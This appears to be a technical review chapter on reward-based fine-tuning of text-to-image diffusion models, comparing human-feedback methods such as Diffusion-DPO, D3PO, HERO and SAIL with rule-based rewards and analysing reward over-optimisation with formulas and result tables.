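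The extra scorers are small and add little computation to image training, but He and colleagues don't know whether the approach would be practical for video. They used no human raters. They list the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward among their "unseen" measures, although GARDO used both to help decide which pictures to penalise. HPS v3 and PickScore are better evidence because GARDO didn't use them.

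### When the scorers share an error

GARDO's selection works only if the extra scorers give low scores to images that exploit the reward. In Hong and colleagues' test, distortion usually did not lower the object detector's score, and the aesthetic predictor tended to score the flawed pictures higher. A picture of a bent tennis racket could therefore rank highly on both. Unless ImageReward ranked it much lower, GARDO would assign it low uncertainty and not apply the penalty.

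Wang and colleagues' PickScore experiment shows how automatic scorers can miss over-optimisation. With standard Flow-GRPO, the combined quality score, an average from three scorers, rose to 1.16 times the original. But the example pictures show nearly identical faces from different starting noise, and bodies with distorted proportions. None of the three scorers measures variety across pictures, and the distorted bodies evidently didn't bring the combined score down.

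A KL penalty with a fixed reference model has the advantage of not depending on another scorer. It discourages any kind of picture that the original model rarely made, including exploits that every available scorer rates highly, but also pictures that people want. He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw between one and nine objects. After 2,000 steps, it drew the right number 77% of the time without a penalty and 41% of the time with a penalty weight of 0.04. On prompts for ten objects, which the original model got right only 1% of the time, the figures were 28% without the penalty and 9% with it. GARDO reached 77% on one to nine objects and 38% on ten.

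The penalty also does nothing about faults the original model already had. If that model often drew bent rackets, a generator that stays close to it will keep drawing them, and a reward that scores bent and straight rackets the same provides no signal for correcting them.

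## Learning the reward from human feedback

A person can see that a tennis racket is bent even when every automatic scorer rates it as highly as a straight one, so human judgement can provide a signal that a fixed reward lacks. But Black and colleagues scored about 50,000 images in a DDPO run, and few people would look through that many to fix one fault. Methods that learn from people differ mainly in how they get more information from fewer judgements.

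### From choices to scores

To train a preference model such as ImageReward or PickScore, developers need a rule that turns people's choices into scores. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. In the version that *OneReward* (2025), a paper on filling in masked parts of pictures, gives for image rewards, the probability that someone prefers picture $x^w$ to picture $x^l$ is

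$$P(x^w \succ x^l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(x^w,c) - r(x^l,c)\big), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

The letters $w$ and $l$ stand for winner and loser, and $r$ is the score from the network being trained. The training loss is $-\log P$, which is small when the network scores the winner much higher than the loser.

Suppose the network scores picture A at 1.2 and picture B at 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a person chooses A is $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$. If the person chooses A, the loss is 0.37, and training widens the gap a little. If the person chooses B, the loss is 1.17, and training narrows the gap with an update a bit more than twice as large. Over many votes, these updates balance when the prediction matches the actual share of votes. If 69 out of 100 people choose A, the gap settles at $\log(69/31) \approx 0.8$.

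The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. A single score from a preference model therefore means little by itself. When votes are unanimous, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so developers have to stop the scores from growing without limit, for example by penalising large weights.

The formula also hides disagreement. If half of the voters always prefer vivid colours and the other half always prefer muted ones, vivid and muted pictures get equal scores, just as they would if nobody cared about colour.

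### Training on stored comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers developed for language models in 2023, does without a separate scoring network. It starts from the formula for the best possible model under a KL penalty, where an image's new probability is its original probability times an exponential of its score. Solving that formula for the score gives

$$r(x,c) = b\log\frac{p_\theta(x\mid c)}{p_0(x\mid c)} + b\log Z(c)$$

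A picture thus has a high implied score if the fine-tuned model $p_\theta$ is much more likely to make it than the original model $p_0$. The last term is the same for every picture with a given prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. What remains is a loss that depends only on the generator's own probabilities:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(b\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w\mid c)}{p_0(x^w\mid c)} - b\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l\mid c)}{p_0(x^l\mid c)}\right)$$

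Minimising it makes winning pictures more probable relative to losing ones. The trainer needs no reward model and doesn't have to generate any images.

A diffusion model's probability for a finished picture is intractable, however. Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the denoising error as a substitute. The trainer adds noise $\epsilon$ to a stored picture and compares how well the current model and the original predict that noise. He, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL*, write the implied score as

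$$r(x,c) \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)\rVert^2 - \lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,c)\rVert^2\Big)$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ and $\epsilon_{\text{ref}}$ are the two models' predictions and $\beta$ plays the role of $b$. Suppose training has lowered the squared error on the winner by 0.0002 and raised it on the loser by 0.0001. With $\beta = 5{,}000$, the value in *SAIL*, the gap is $2{,}500 \times 0.0003 = 0.75$, and the implied chance of choosing the winner is 68%.

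The loss would be the same if the error had risen by 0.0001 on the winner and by 0.0004 on the loser. Diffusion-DPO can therefore reduce the loss while the model's error rises on both pictures, as long as it rises more on the loser. A later variant, MaPO, also raises the probability of the winners directly.

Diffusion-DPO was trained on the second version of Pick-a-Pic, the dataset of choices between images made by users of a web app. Without ties, which make up 12% of the data, it has 851,293 pairs for 58,960 prompts. According to Lamba and colleagues, training on these pairs significantly improved the visual appeal and prompt alignment of Stable Diffusion XL, which is larger than the early versions. A variant trained on AI-generated preferences did about as well.

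To test whether so many human choices are necessary, He and colleagues trained a generator on 50,000 of the human-labeled pairs with Diffusion-DPO, then used it to label its own images. In their method, SAIL, the generator makes eight images for each new prompt, and the program computes their implied scores, averaged over 10 random draws of noise. The highest- and lowest-scoring images become a new pair. Training continues on a mixture of these pairs and the human-labeled ones, for three rounds on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two on XL.

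| Model | Human pairs | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | HPS v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | – | 20.62 | −0.013 | 5.38 | 26.21 |
| – with Diffusion-DPO | 851,000 | 21.07 | 0.206 | 5.48 | 26.57 |
| – with SAIL | 50,000 | 21.00 | 0.233 | 5.49 | 26.75 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | – | 22.13 | 0.689 | 6.04 | 26.80 |
| – with Diffusion-DPO | 851,000 | 22.59 | 0.934 | 6.02 | 27.27 |
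| – with SAIL | 50,000 | 22.51 | 0.984 | 6.16 | 27.32 |

SAIL matches or slightly exceeds Diffusion-DPO on every scorer except PickScore, using 6% of the human data. PickScore and Diffusion-DPO were both trained on choices made by users of the same web app, so PickScore is the scorer most likely to favour Diffusion-DPO. Most of the 851,000 choices used to train Diffusion-DPO evidently added little that these scorers can measure.

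However, SAIL receives no new human feedback after the first stage. If the generator learned a wrong preference from the first 50,000 pairs, its own labels would repeat the mistake, which is one reason to keep human pairs in the mixture. Diffusion-DPO has a related weakness because its pairs show pictures that other models made before training began. Lamba and colleagues note that such data can become less relevant as the generator changes.

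### Asking about the current model's images

In *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023) instead collected judgements during training. In their method, D3PO, the current generator makes several pictures for a prompt, people say which are better, and a DPO-style loss updates the generator, which then makes the next round of pictures.

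Applying DPO to the whole chain of denoising steps would need too much memory. Each step takes about 6 gigabytes, so a chain of 20 would need more than 100. D3PO therefore applies the loss to one step at a time:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t,c)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t,c)}\right)$$

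These are the bell-curve probabilities that DDPO uses, so they are easy to compute. One comparison of finished pictures now provides a training example for each of the 20 steps. This assumes that every step towards the better picture was better than the matching step towards the worse one. Nobody can check this assumption by eye, because the early steps look like static.

The mathematical justification for the loss is also incomplete. Yang and colleagues leave out the normalising term, $\log Z$ in the DPO formula above, which cancels only if the two pictures are at the same noisy state. They start each group of pictures from the same noise, so the term cancels at the first step. After that the noisy states differ, so the loss is better seen as a reasonable rule of thumb.

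To test D3PO, Yang and colleagues replaced the human with a program that reported only which of two pictures had the larger file, the smaller file or the higher aesthetic score. D3PO did nearly as well as methods that received the actual values. Asking people for comparisons instead of ratings therefore loses little.

The hand experiment used the prompt "1 hand", which Stable Diffusion 1.5 usually draws badly. A person marked the deformed hands among 1,000 pictures in each of five rounds, and D3PO treated every unmarked picture as better than every marked one. The share of normal hands rose, and more of them had five fingers, although Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some deformities remained. In a similar experiment with an anime generator, the share of deformed characters fell sharply, then levelled off.

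The safety experiment used 14 suggestive prompts, such as "provocative art" and "ambiguous beauty", which can produce either explicit or harmless pictures. One person labelled 1,000 pictures in each of 10 rounds and another checked the labels. By the end, the generator consistently made safe pictures for these prompts. Yang and colleagues did not test other prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the generator also became safer on those or became worse at drawing harmless subjects.

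D3PO had the best human evidence for prompt alignment. In each of 10 training rounds, sixteen people compared two pictures for each of 4,000 prompts. Five other people then judged pictures for 300 prompts. D3PO's pictures received 55.7% of their preferences, compared with 14.7% for the original model and 18.7% for a simpler method that reweights the ordinary training loss by reward. Using different people for training and testing makes this result more convincing.

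Learning a reward from human feedback takes many labels. Hiranaka and colleagues put the number at 5,000 to 10,000 judgements per task, which fits the hand and safety experiments. The alignment experiment used about 40,000 comparisons. A company could collect enough labels to fix a common fault, but an individual who wants a particular kind of picture could not.

### Good, bad and best

Hiranaka and colleagues designed HERO to work with about a tenth as many labels. It trains one copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for one prompt, in rounds of 64 pictures (128 for hands). Each round has five steps:

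1. The generator makes the pictures. A person marks the good ones, which leaves the rest as bad, and picks the best of the good ones.
2. A small network learns to place the good pictures near the best one and the bad pictures further away.
3. Each picture's similarity to the best one becomes its reward.
4. DDPO updates the generator with these rewards.
5. The next round starts from noise close to the noise that produced the good pictures.

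The network in step 2 has three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. It takes a picture's latent and produces a vector of 4,096 numbers. During training, a few more layers turn this vector into a shorter one for computing the loss. With $S$ as the cosine similarity between two of these shorter vectors, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big\{0,\ S(\text{best},\text{bad}) - S(\text{best},\text{good}) + 0.5\big\}\Big]$$

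where the average runs over pairs of one good and one bad picture. If a good picture has a similarity of 0.8 to the best and a bad one has 0.5, the loss is 0.2. It reaches zero once the good picture is ahead by at least 0.5.

The formula in the paper has the two similarities reversed. That order would be correct for distances, but the paper defines $S$ as a similarity, so minimising the printed version would push good pictures away from the best one. The surrounding text describes the opposite, so the mistake is probably in the formula and not in the experiments.

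After this training, HERO drops the extra layers and compares the longer vectors, $E(z)$, directly. A picture with latent $z_0$ receives the reward

$$R(z_0) = \frac{E(z_0)\cdot E(z_0^{\text{best}})}{\lVert E(z_0)\rVert\,\lVert E(z_0^{\text{best}})\rVert}$$

The best picture gets 1, and the others get lower scores the more they differ from it. This turns a yes-or-no label into a graded score. A good picture that is nearly the best scores higher than one that barely passed, and a bad picture that almost passed scores higher than a complete failure. The person supplied only the broad groups, so the finer grading comes from the network.

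Unlike a preference model such as ImageReward, which scores pictures that no person has seen, HERO's network scores only pictures that the person has just labelled. The reward also changes every round, because each round has a new best picture.

To save time, HERO applies the DDPO update only to the last few denoising steps. For hands, using five steps instead of 20 cut the training time per round from 595 seconds to 150.

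### Starting from noise that worked

The starting noise strongly affects a picture's layout, so noise that led to a good picture is likely to do so again. After the first round, HERO draws half of its new starting points near the noise behind the best picture and spreads the rest over the noise behind all the good ones:

$$\pi(z_T) = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{N}\big(z_T^{\text{best}},\ 0.1\,I\big) + \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{N}\big(z_T^{(i)},\ 0.1\,I\big)$$

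Here $n$ is the number of good pictures and $z_T^{(i)}$ is the noise that produced the $i$-th one. Two samples drawn around the same ordinary noise in this way have a cosine similarity of about $1/1.1 \approx 0.91$, compared with near zero for two fresh samples of ordinary noise, so they tend to produce related pictures.

Hiranaka and colleagues compared ways of choosing the starting noise on the prompt "a black cat sitting inside a cardboard box". Drawing every starting point near the noise that produced the best picture gave a final success rate of 70.8%, but early training was unstable. Spreading the starting points evenly across the noise behind all the good pictures gave a similar rate. Drawing half the points each way did best, at 75%. Ordinary random noise produced less improvement for the same number of labels.

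As written, the formula also makes the noise stronger in each round. The generator is designed for noise with a variance of 1, but each new batch adds 0.1 to the variance of the one before. The variance reaches about 1.7 by the eighth batch unless the software rescales the noise. The paper's proof that the noise stays close to what the generator is designed for covers only one such addition.

HERO uses the saved noise at test time as well as in training. The published success rates therefore describe the trained generator together with a set of promising starting points. Hiranaka and colleagues don't report how the fully trained models perform from ordinary noise, so it is unclear how much of the improvement is in the weights, and someone who downloaded only the weights should expect lower success rates.

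### What a few hundred labels achieved

On the prompt "1 hand", HERO generated normal hands 34.2% of the time after 1,152 human judgements. D3PO had reached 33.3% after 5,000 judgements. The rate for the original model was 11.9%, and using a longer prompt written by GPT-4 lowered it to 7.5%. DreamBooth, which fine-tunes a generator on a few example pictures, reached 28% with four pictures that the raters had chosen.

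HERO's raters also choose the best picture in each round. Hiranaka and colleagues estimate that each choice takes at most as much effort as 20 ordinary labels, which would bring the total to the equivalent of 1,332 labels. The raters spent about half a second labelling each picture and up to 10 seconds choosing the best. At that speed, the hand experiment needed about 11 minutes of labelling, compared with about 42 minutes for 5,000 labels. Some labels were probably wrong, though, because half a second is very little time to count fingers.

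Part of the saving may come from comparing a whole batch at once. D3PO compares pictures in groups of seven, and a group in which every hand is deformed provides no training signal. If 11.9% of hands are normal and the pictures are independent, this happens in about 41% of groups at the start of training. A batch of 128 will almost always contain some normal hands.

The comparison with D3PO is inexact because Hiranaka and colleagues took the 33.3% success rate from the D3PO paper instead of running the method themselves. Their own raters required exactly five fingers, exactly one thumb and a physically possible pose, and Yang and colleagues' rater may have been more or less strict. A fourfold reduction in labels is plausible, but the 0.9-point difference in success is not meaningful. About two-thirds of the hands were still wrong with either method.

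HERO did much better on four other prompts, with 512 labels each:

| Prompt | Original model | GPT-4 prompt | DreamBooth | DDPO with PickScore | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One blue rose in a vase | 35.4% | 47.9% | 47.9% | 71.0% | 80.7% |
| A black cat sitting inside a cardboard box | 42.2% | 36.5% | 45.3% | 55.5% | 75.0% |
| Narcissus by a spring, with its reflection | 40.6% | 27.6% | 85.4% | 61.5% | 91.2% |
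| Mountains viewed from a train window | 41.2% | 93.8% | 92.2% | 37.5% | 99.5% |

The PickScore runs lasted 50 rounds instead of eight and still did worse than HERO on every prompt. On the mountain prompt, PickScore brought no improvement. Hiranaka and colleagues suggest that people usually prefer a landscape without a window frame in the way, so a general preference model discourages what this prompt asks for. A person labelling pictures for this prompt can judge them by what it asks for.

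For the same prompt, however, rewriting the text with GPT-4 worked almost as well as HERO and needed no labels. HERO's advantage is clearest for the rose and the cat, where the hard part is getting several details right at once. Results for those two tasks also varied most between raters, with standard deviations of 11.5 and 13 points.

Only three people took part in these four tests, and each judged the results of the training they had guided. A rater who had spent eight rounds choosing a certain kind of cat may have been more willing to accept that kind at the end. The same three people judged the other methods, which makes the comparison fairer, but Hiranaka and colleagues don't say that the raters were unaware of which method made each picture. Separate raters, as in D3PO's alignment test, would have been better.

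HERO also depends on the original model producing a matching picture now and then. Hiranaka and colleagues assume that it can, and they aim to make such pictures more common. If the first 64 pictures were all bad, there would be no best picture to imitate.

### Where the gains come from

Hiranaka and colleagues removed parts of the reward one at a time on the narcissus prompt, with 512 labels and 200 test pictures for each version:

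| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Similarity to the best picture (full HERO) | 0.91 |
| Similarity to the average good picture | 0.82 |
| 1 for good pictures, 0 for bad ones | 0.78 |
| Similarity to the average good picture, without the learned network | 0.76 |

The original model scores about 0.40 on this prompt, so plain yes-or-no rewards already provide most of the improvement. The full method adds another 13 points, more than the choice of 200 test pictures would normally explain. But these results come from one prompt, and another run of the same version might score somewhat differently. The ranking is reasonable evidence that graded rewards help when labels are scarce, but weaker evidence of how much they help.

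### Safety, quality and variety

For the safety test, Hiranaka and colleagues used HERO to train a generator on the single prompt "sexy", with a person rejecting the explicit pictures. The share of safe pictures rose from 57.5% to 87.0% on D3PO's 14 suggestive prompts, none of which were used in the HERO training.

This is a harder test than D3PO's, which measured safety on the training prompts, and the method used about 500 labels instead of 10,000. A person's feedback on which pictures are unsafe seems to carry over to related prompts. Still, 13% of the pictures remained unsafe, and the 14 prompts all resemble the training prompt in subject and tone. The test also reused the saved noise, and noise that produced a clothed figure for one prompt may well do the same for another, even if the model has learned little about safety.

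A second test examined whether personal taste transfers to a new prompt. One rater had guided the mountain model towards green scenery and another had guided it towards snow, giving two versions. When both versions generated a hiker looking at mountains from a hill, the first kept the green scenery and the second kept the snow. Whether this is a benefit depends on the user, since the new prompt mentioned neither grass nor snow.

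Hiranaka and colleagues also checked whether success came at the expense of other qualities. For each of the five training prompts, they measured the variety of a batch of $N$ pictures as

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j} \text{CLIPSim}(I_i, I_j)$$

which is 1 minus the average CLIP similarity between two pictures. Variety fell slightly compared with the original model, as one would expect when the pictures start from related noise. It was usually higher than DreamBooth's, except on the cat and mountain prompts. CLIP scores for prompt alignment generally rose.

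They measured "aesthetic quality" with ImageReward, which stayed roughly level during training and was higher than for the other methods on three of the five tasks. This is mildly reassuring, but a picture could become less attractive and keep its ImageReward score by including a vase that the prompt asked for and earlier versions left out. They did not compute FID or ask people to rate quality. They also published no measure of the safety model's quality on harmless prompts, where earlier safety methods did much of their unnoticed damage.

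### Renewing the reward in rounds

Training a separate generator for every prompt is impractical for a public image service. Developers of large generators use a slower version of the same idea, in which people label new pictures between training runs and a general reward model learns from the labels.

*Seedream 2.0* (2025), which covers an earlier version of ByteDance's generator, describes one such cycle. The developers first train the generator against the existing reward models. Annotators then compare pictures from the improved generator, and the developers use these comparisons to train a new reward model that detects its typical failures. They then train the generator against this new model and repeat the cycle. The developers found this more stable than changing the reward continuously during training.

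In principle, the cycle corrects the main weakness of a fixed reward, because annotators see the strange pictures that the last round of training encouraged. The published evidence for its effect is thin, consisting of rising training rewards and some example pictures.

Other developers have tried to make each label more informative or quicker to give. Annotators for *Z-Image* (2025) click on the parts of a prompt that a picture fails to show, so each label identifies what went wrong. For DPO, the same team limited its pairs to properties that can be checked objectively, because collecting large numbers of pairs about beauty and style was slow and needed experts. Vision-language models produce many candidate pairs, and people work only on those. This speeds up labelling but brings back a limit of hand-designed rewards, since the developers again decide in advance which properties to reward.

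The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a portrait reward that covers plausible anatomy and facial proportions. D3PO and HERO tried to correct similar anatomical errors in hands.

### A reward for one person

HERO's raters preferred different images of mountains, and a single Bradley–Terry score would have averaged their tastes. Several recent methods instead fit a separate reward to each user. *Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this with choices that users have already made, so they don't have to be present during training.

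They first build a network that scores any picture on 50 visual dimensions, which they derived from about 500 attributes such as art style, colour palette and mood. A user's reward is a weighted sum of these scores, $r_u(c,x) = \lambda_u\cdot s(c,x)$, where $s$ contains the 50 scores and $\lambda_u$ the user's weights. The weights come from the Bradley–Terry formula, with a penalty that keeps them from growing too large:

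$$\hat\lambda_u = \arg\max_\lambda\ \sum_i \log\sigma\big(\lambda\cdot\Delta s_i\big) - \gamma\lVert\lambda\rVert^2$$

Here $\Delta s_i$ is the difference in scores between the picture the user chose and the one they rejected, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. A user with 15 recorded choices provides too little data to fit 50 independent weights, so in the full version each user starts from shared weights, and the penalty applies only to departures from them.

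Bai and colleagues tested personal rewards on 631 Pick-a-Pic users, some with as few as 11 choices to learn from. These rewards predicted about 77% of each user's held-out choices, while one set of weights for everyone predicted about 70%. Some of the apparent error in a general preference model is therefore real disagreement between people, and more data would not remove it from a single shared score.

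The generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, stays frozen. To make a picture, the program adjusts the starting noise over 30 gradient steps to raise the user's reward. GPT-5.5, given a profile based on the user's past choices, preferred the results to the ordinary model's in 63.0% of comparisons. Scores on general measures such as PickScore and HPS barely changed, which suggests that the pictures became more personal and not just more attractive. The users never saw the new pictures, so the 63.0% measures agreement with GPT-5.5's estimate of their taste.

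*Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) also starts from a user's earlier choices, but uses a vision-language model to infer which qualities matter to that person and describe them in words. These criteria are easier to read than 50 weights, though the model's description of the user may be wrong.

Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization*, return to live feedback. They consider a user who has an exact picture in mind, such as a childhood street, and can't get any closer to it by rewriting the prompt, but can still recognise which of several new pictures is closest. Their method makes a small set of pictures, uses the user's choices to guide the generator and repeats this for a limited number of rounds. Thirty people rated the results, which were promising compared with five other methods.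 In this setting, the person giving feedback also knows the true goal, so they can check the final picture against it directly.

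## Does learning from people avoid these failures?

The usual argument for replacing hand-designed rewards with human feedback has four premises:

1. A fixed rule omits part of what people want from a picture.
2. Strong training exploits the omission.
3. Human judgements contain the missing part.
4. A reward learned from those judgements keeps the missing part under equally strong training.

The file-size experiments support the claims about rules. Neither reward required a recognisable animal, and with enough training the animals disappeared. But leaving a quality out of the reward only does harm if the generator can raise its score by letting that quality decline and nothing else in training preserves it. The claims about human judgement are harder to establish.

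### What human judgements contain

A preference dataset usually records only which of two pictures a rater chose, not the specific flaws the rater could see, such as a bent tennis racket. That choice combines judgments about beauty, accuracy and flaws. Ban and colleagues note that votes capture general appeal well but carry little information about specific requirements, such as whether every requested object is present. If a rater picks the prettier picture without noticing that a requested dog is missing, the preference model learns to favor that picture despite the omission.

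Asking annotators directly about flaws may help. For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues had annotators tick boxes for problems such as malformed bodies and rate each picture on seven-point scales before ranking the pictures. In Hong and colleagues' test, ImageReward scored the unflawed picture higher more often than HPS did. But the two scorers use different networks and data, so the extra questions are only one possible reason.

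Raters also disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators diverged on about 39% of 10,000 comparisons between text answers. For images, *Human Preference Score v2* set no fixed standard for accepting an annotation, because preference is subjective. A developer who discards unusual votes to remove careless raters may therefore also discard minority tastes.

Fatigue is another likely source of error, since a single person labelled 10,000 pictures for D3PO's safety experiment. Random mistakes by tired raters largely cancel out over many votes, but if raters start choosing whichever picture looks better at first glance, their mistakes all favour the same kind of picture and more votes don't remove them.

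### The trouble with freezing a preference model

A preference model trained on human judgements and then frozen would still be a fixed proxy, even if those judgements reflected everything people want. The exponential formula for the best model under a KL penalty is the same whether the score comes from a rule or from people. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), an analysis of training language models on human feedback, explains why the reward model's errors may be worst for high scores. The reward model learns from the initial model's outputs, which mostly deserve low scores, so its training data includes few outputs like those that fine-tuning later produces.

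Image generators have exploited such errors. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024), a generator trained by following the gradient of ImageReward quickly earned a higher reward, but its pictures filled with excessive detail and fine noise. According to *AutoRubric-T2I*, preference models also tend to overvalue bright lighting, high contrast, sharp detail and compositions centred on people.

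Ban and colleagues tested whether more human data solves the problem. They trained a preference model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where users choose between the outputs of competing models. They then used it to train two strong recent generators, Flux.2-dev and Ideogram 4, and repeated the experiment with PickScore as the reward. On Flux.2-dev, both rewards kept rising after picture quality had levelled off and begun to fall.

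The table shows how often two AI judges preferred the trained model's pictures to the original's, so 50% means no change. Each figure comes from the best of five checkpoints between steps 30 and 150. The Ideogram runs also included a reward for correct text.

| Generator | Preference reward | Judge: Gemini 3.5 Flash | Judge: GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux.2-dev | Arena votes | 50.7% | 41.7% |
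| Flux.2-dev | PickScore | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| Ideogram 4 | Arena votes | 26.6% | 28.5% |
| Ideogram 4 | PickScore | 33.4% | 40.3% |

When used as rewards, neither preference model clearly improved Flux.2-dev, and both made Ideogram 4 worse. AI judges can be wrong, but two of them agree on both declines.

More votes help, though slowly. When Ban and colleagues combined the preference model with checklists, the win rate on Flux.2-dev was 53.7% with 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with all 5.6 million. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

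### Correcting exploits as they appear

Defenders of human feedback can reply that the mistake is freezing the reward. If people keep judging the current model's pictures, as in HERO (Hiranaka and colleagues) and D3PO (Yang and colleagues), they can reject each exploit when it appears.

The earlier example with three kinds of image shows how this could work. Exploits made up only 0.01% of the original model's output, but 4.5% when the true value was near its peak. At that point, a batch of 64 pictures, the size HERO uses for most prompts, would contain at least one exploit about 95% of the time. The rater could mark it down before exploits dominated the output.

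However, human ratings can prevent an exploit only if the raters recognise it. If they overlook a flaw, as people did when a robot hand only appeared to grasp a ball, training can make that flaw more common, and further ratings by the same people won't correct it.

A convincing test would need two training runs, one with a frozen reward and one with a reward that people keep updating. Both would have to continue well past the point where the frozen reward fails. Throughout, people not involved in the training would compare each run's images with the original model's, without knowing which was which. If fresh feedback prevents over-optimisation, image quality in the updated run should level off instead of falling.

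Such a test now seems feasible. *Correction Training for Diffusion Models* (2026) used a service that collects thousands of human judgements in a few minutes, and based each comparison on 800 of them. Judging 20 checkpoints from each run, with 800 judgements per checkpoint, would take 32,000 judgements in total.

No one seems to have published such a test for an image generator. The human-feedback experiments with HERO and D3PO typically lasted 10 rounds or fewer, and they measured task success rather than continuing to the point where quality might fall. *Fake it till You Make it* (2025) retrained an image reward model in every round, using the generator's latest pictures. The reward model improved each time, until the gains became marginal. But the method used no new human labels, so the results don't show whether people would catch exploits.

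Research on other kinds of AI comes somewhat closer. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), people labelled new gameplay clips about every six hours, or roughly 40 times over the full training schedule. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two rounds of feedback on an agent that builds towers on request, covering 55,000 episodes and then 66,000. The agent improved in each round, but two rounds are too few to show whether new exploits would have followed.

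The most relevant evidence comes from language models with simulated raters. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model for four rounds. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions in place of people. They trained a much smaller reward model on these comparisons, then trained the language model against it for 6,000 steps.

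Over-optimisation decreased with each round, but some remained after the fourth round in every set-up, and most methods gained little after the third. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked far better than the alternatives. Restarting the language model from its original version each round was also reliable, whereas models that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. HERO and D3PO continue from the current generator, so correcting the reward might not undo what the generator has already learned.

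The simulated rater defined the true goal in this study, so it could not overlook anything. Over-optimisation remained even so, and human raters would add their own mistakes.

Some of the benefit of online feedback may also come from new pictures rather than new judgements. Liu and colleagues tested DPO with a fixed scorer in place of people. DPO worked better when the training pictures came from a copy of the model updated every 40 steps than when they all came from the original model.

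### Where a rule may be the better signal

For some prompts, a rule can state almost exactly what the user asked for, such as four giraffes in a picture or the right letters on a sign. Such a rule gives no extra points for a beautiful background when the number of giraffes is wrong.

Rewards learned from preferences can make a generator worse at tasks such as counting objects and rendering text. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Flux.1-dev on HPS v2, and its accuracy on GenEval's counting prompts fell from 71.6% to 62.8%. But in *RubricRL*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2025) found that training a different generator on HPS v2 raised its counting accuracy from 45.6% to 51.3%, while training it on UnifiedReward, another learned scorer, lowered it to 41.6%. Ban and colleagues found that their training could substantially damage Ideogram 4's text rendering, so they added the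 reward for correct text.

Liu and colleagues' Flow-GRPO experiments provide the best evidence for rules. Their reward for counting is

$$r = 1-\frac{|N_{\text{made}}-N_{\text{asked}}|}{N_{\text{asked}}}$$

so three giraffes instead of four earn 0.75. For positions and colours, the generator gets part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest for putting them in the right place or giving them the right colour. The text reward uses the edit distance $N_e$, the smallest number of single-letter changes that would correct the text:

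$$r = \max\left(1-\frac{N_e}{N_{\text{letters}}},\ 0\right)$$

A sign that should say "Bakery" but says "Bakkery" needs one change to a six-letter word, so it earns 0.83.

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on each task with and without a KL penalty. They then measured the quality of its pictures on a separate, varied set of prompts:

| Training | Task score | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
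|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 (GenEval), 0.59 (text) | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 2.94 |
| GenEval, with penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 | 3.15 |
| Text, with penalty | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 3.42 |

Without the penalty, all five quality measures fell on both tasks. The generator learned the tasks about as well with the penalty, and three of the five measures ended above the original model's. A study by He and colleagues also found that an unpenalised text reward damaged the pictures.

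This weakens the argument for learned rewards, because human judgements aren't the only way to make up for what a rule omits. Here the rule omitted image quality, but the original model already provided it and the penalty preserved it.

The new skills also carried over to other prompts. GenEval accuracy on positions rose from 0.24 to 0.99. After training on 60 kinds of object, a generator scored 0.90 overall on 20 kinds it hadn't trained on, up from 0.64. After training to draw two to four objects, it drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. On T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with quite different objects and relationships, the score for positions rose from 0.285 to 0.545. The score for textures, which the reward didn't cover, fell slightly, from 0.734 to 0.724.

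The text result is narrower, since every prompt in that task asked for a sign with certain words on it.

### Comparing pictures instead of scoring them

Learned rewards may also fail because of how training uses their scores. Preference models often give similar pictures nearly identical scores, and Wang and colleagues blame normalisation for magnifying the small differences into what they call an "illusory advantage". In their HPS v2 run, the reward kept rising while the pictures became severely over-saturated, and quality collapsed at around step 160. A run with UnifiedReward drifted towards unnaturally dark pictures.

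Their remedy, Pref-GRPO, has a vision-language model compare every pair of pictures in a group of $G$. Each picture's reward is the share of comparisons it wins:

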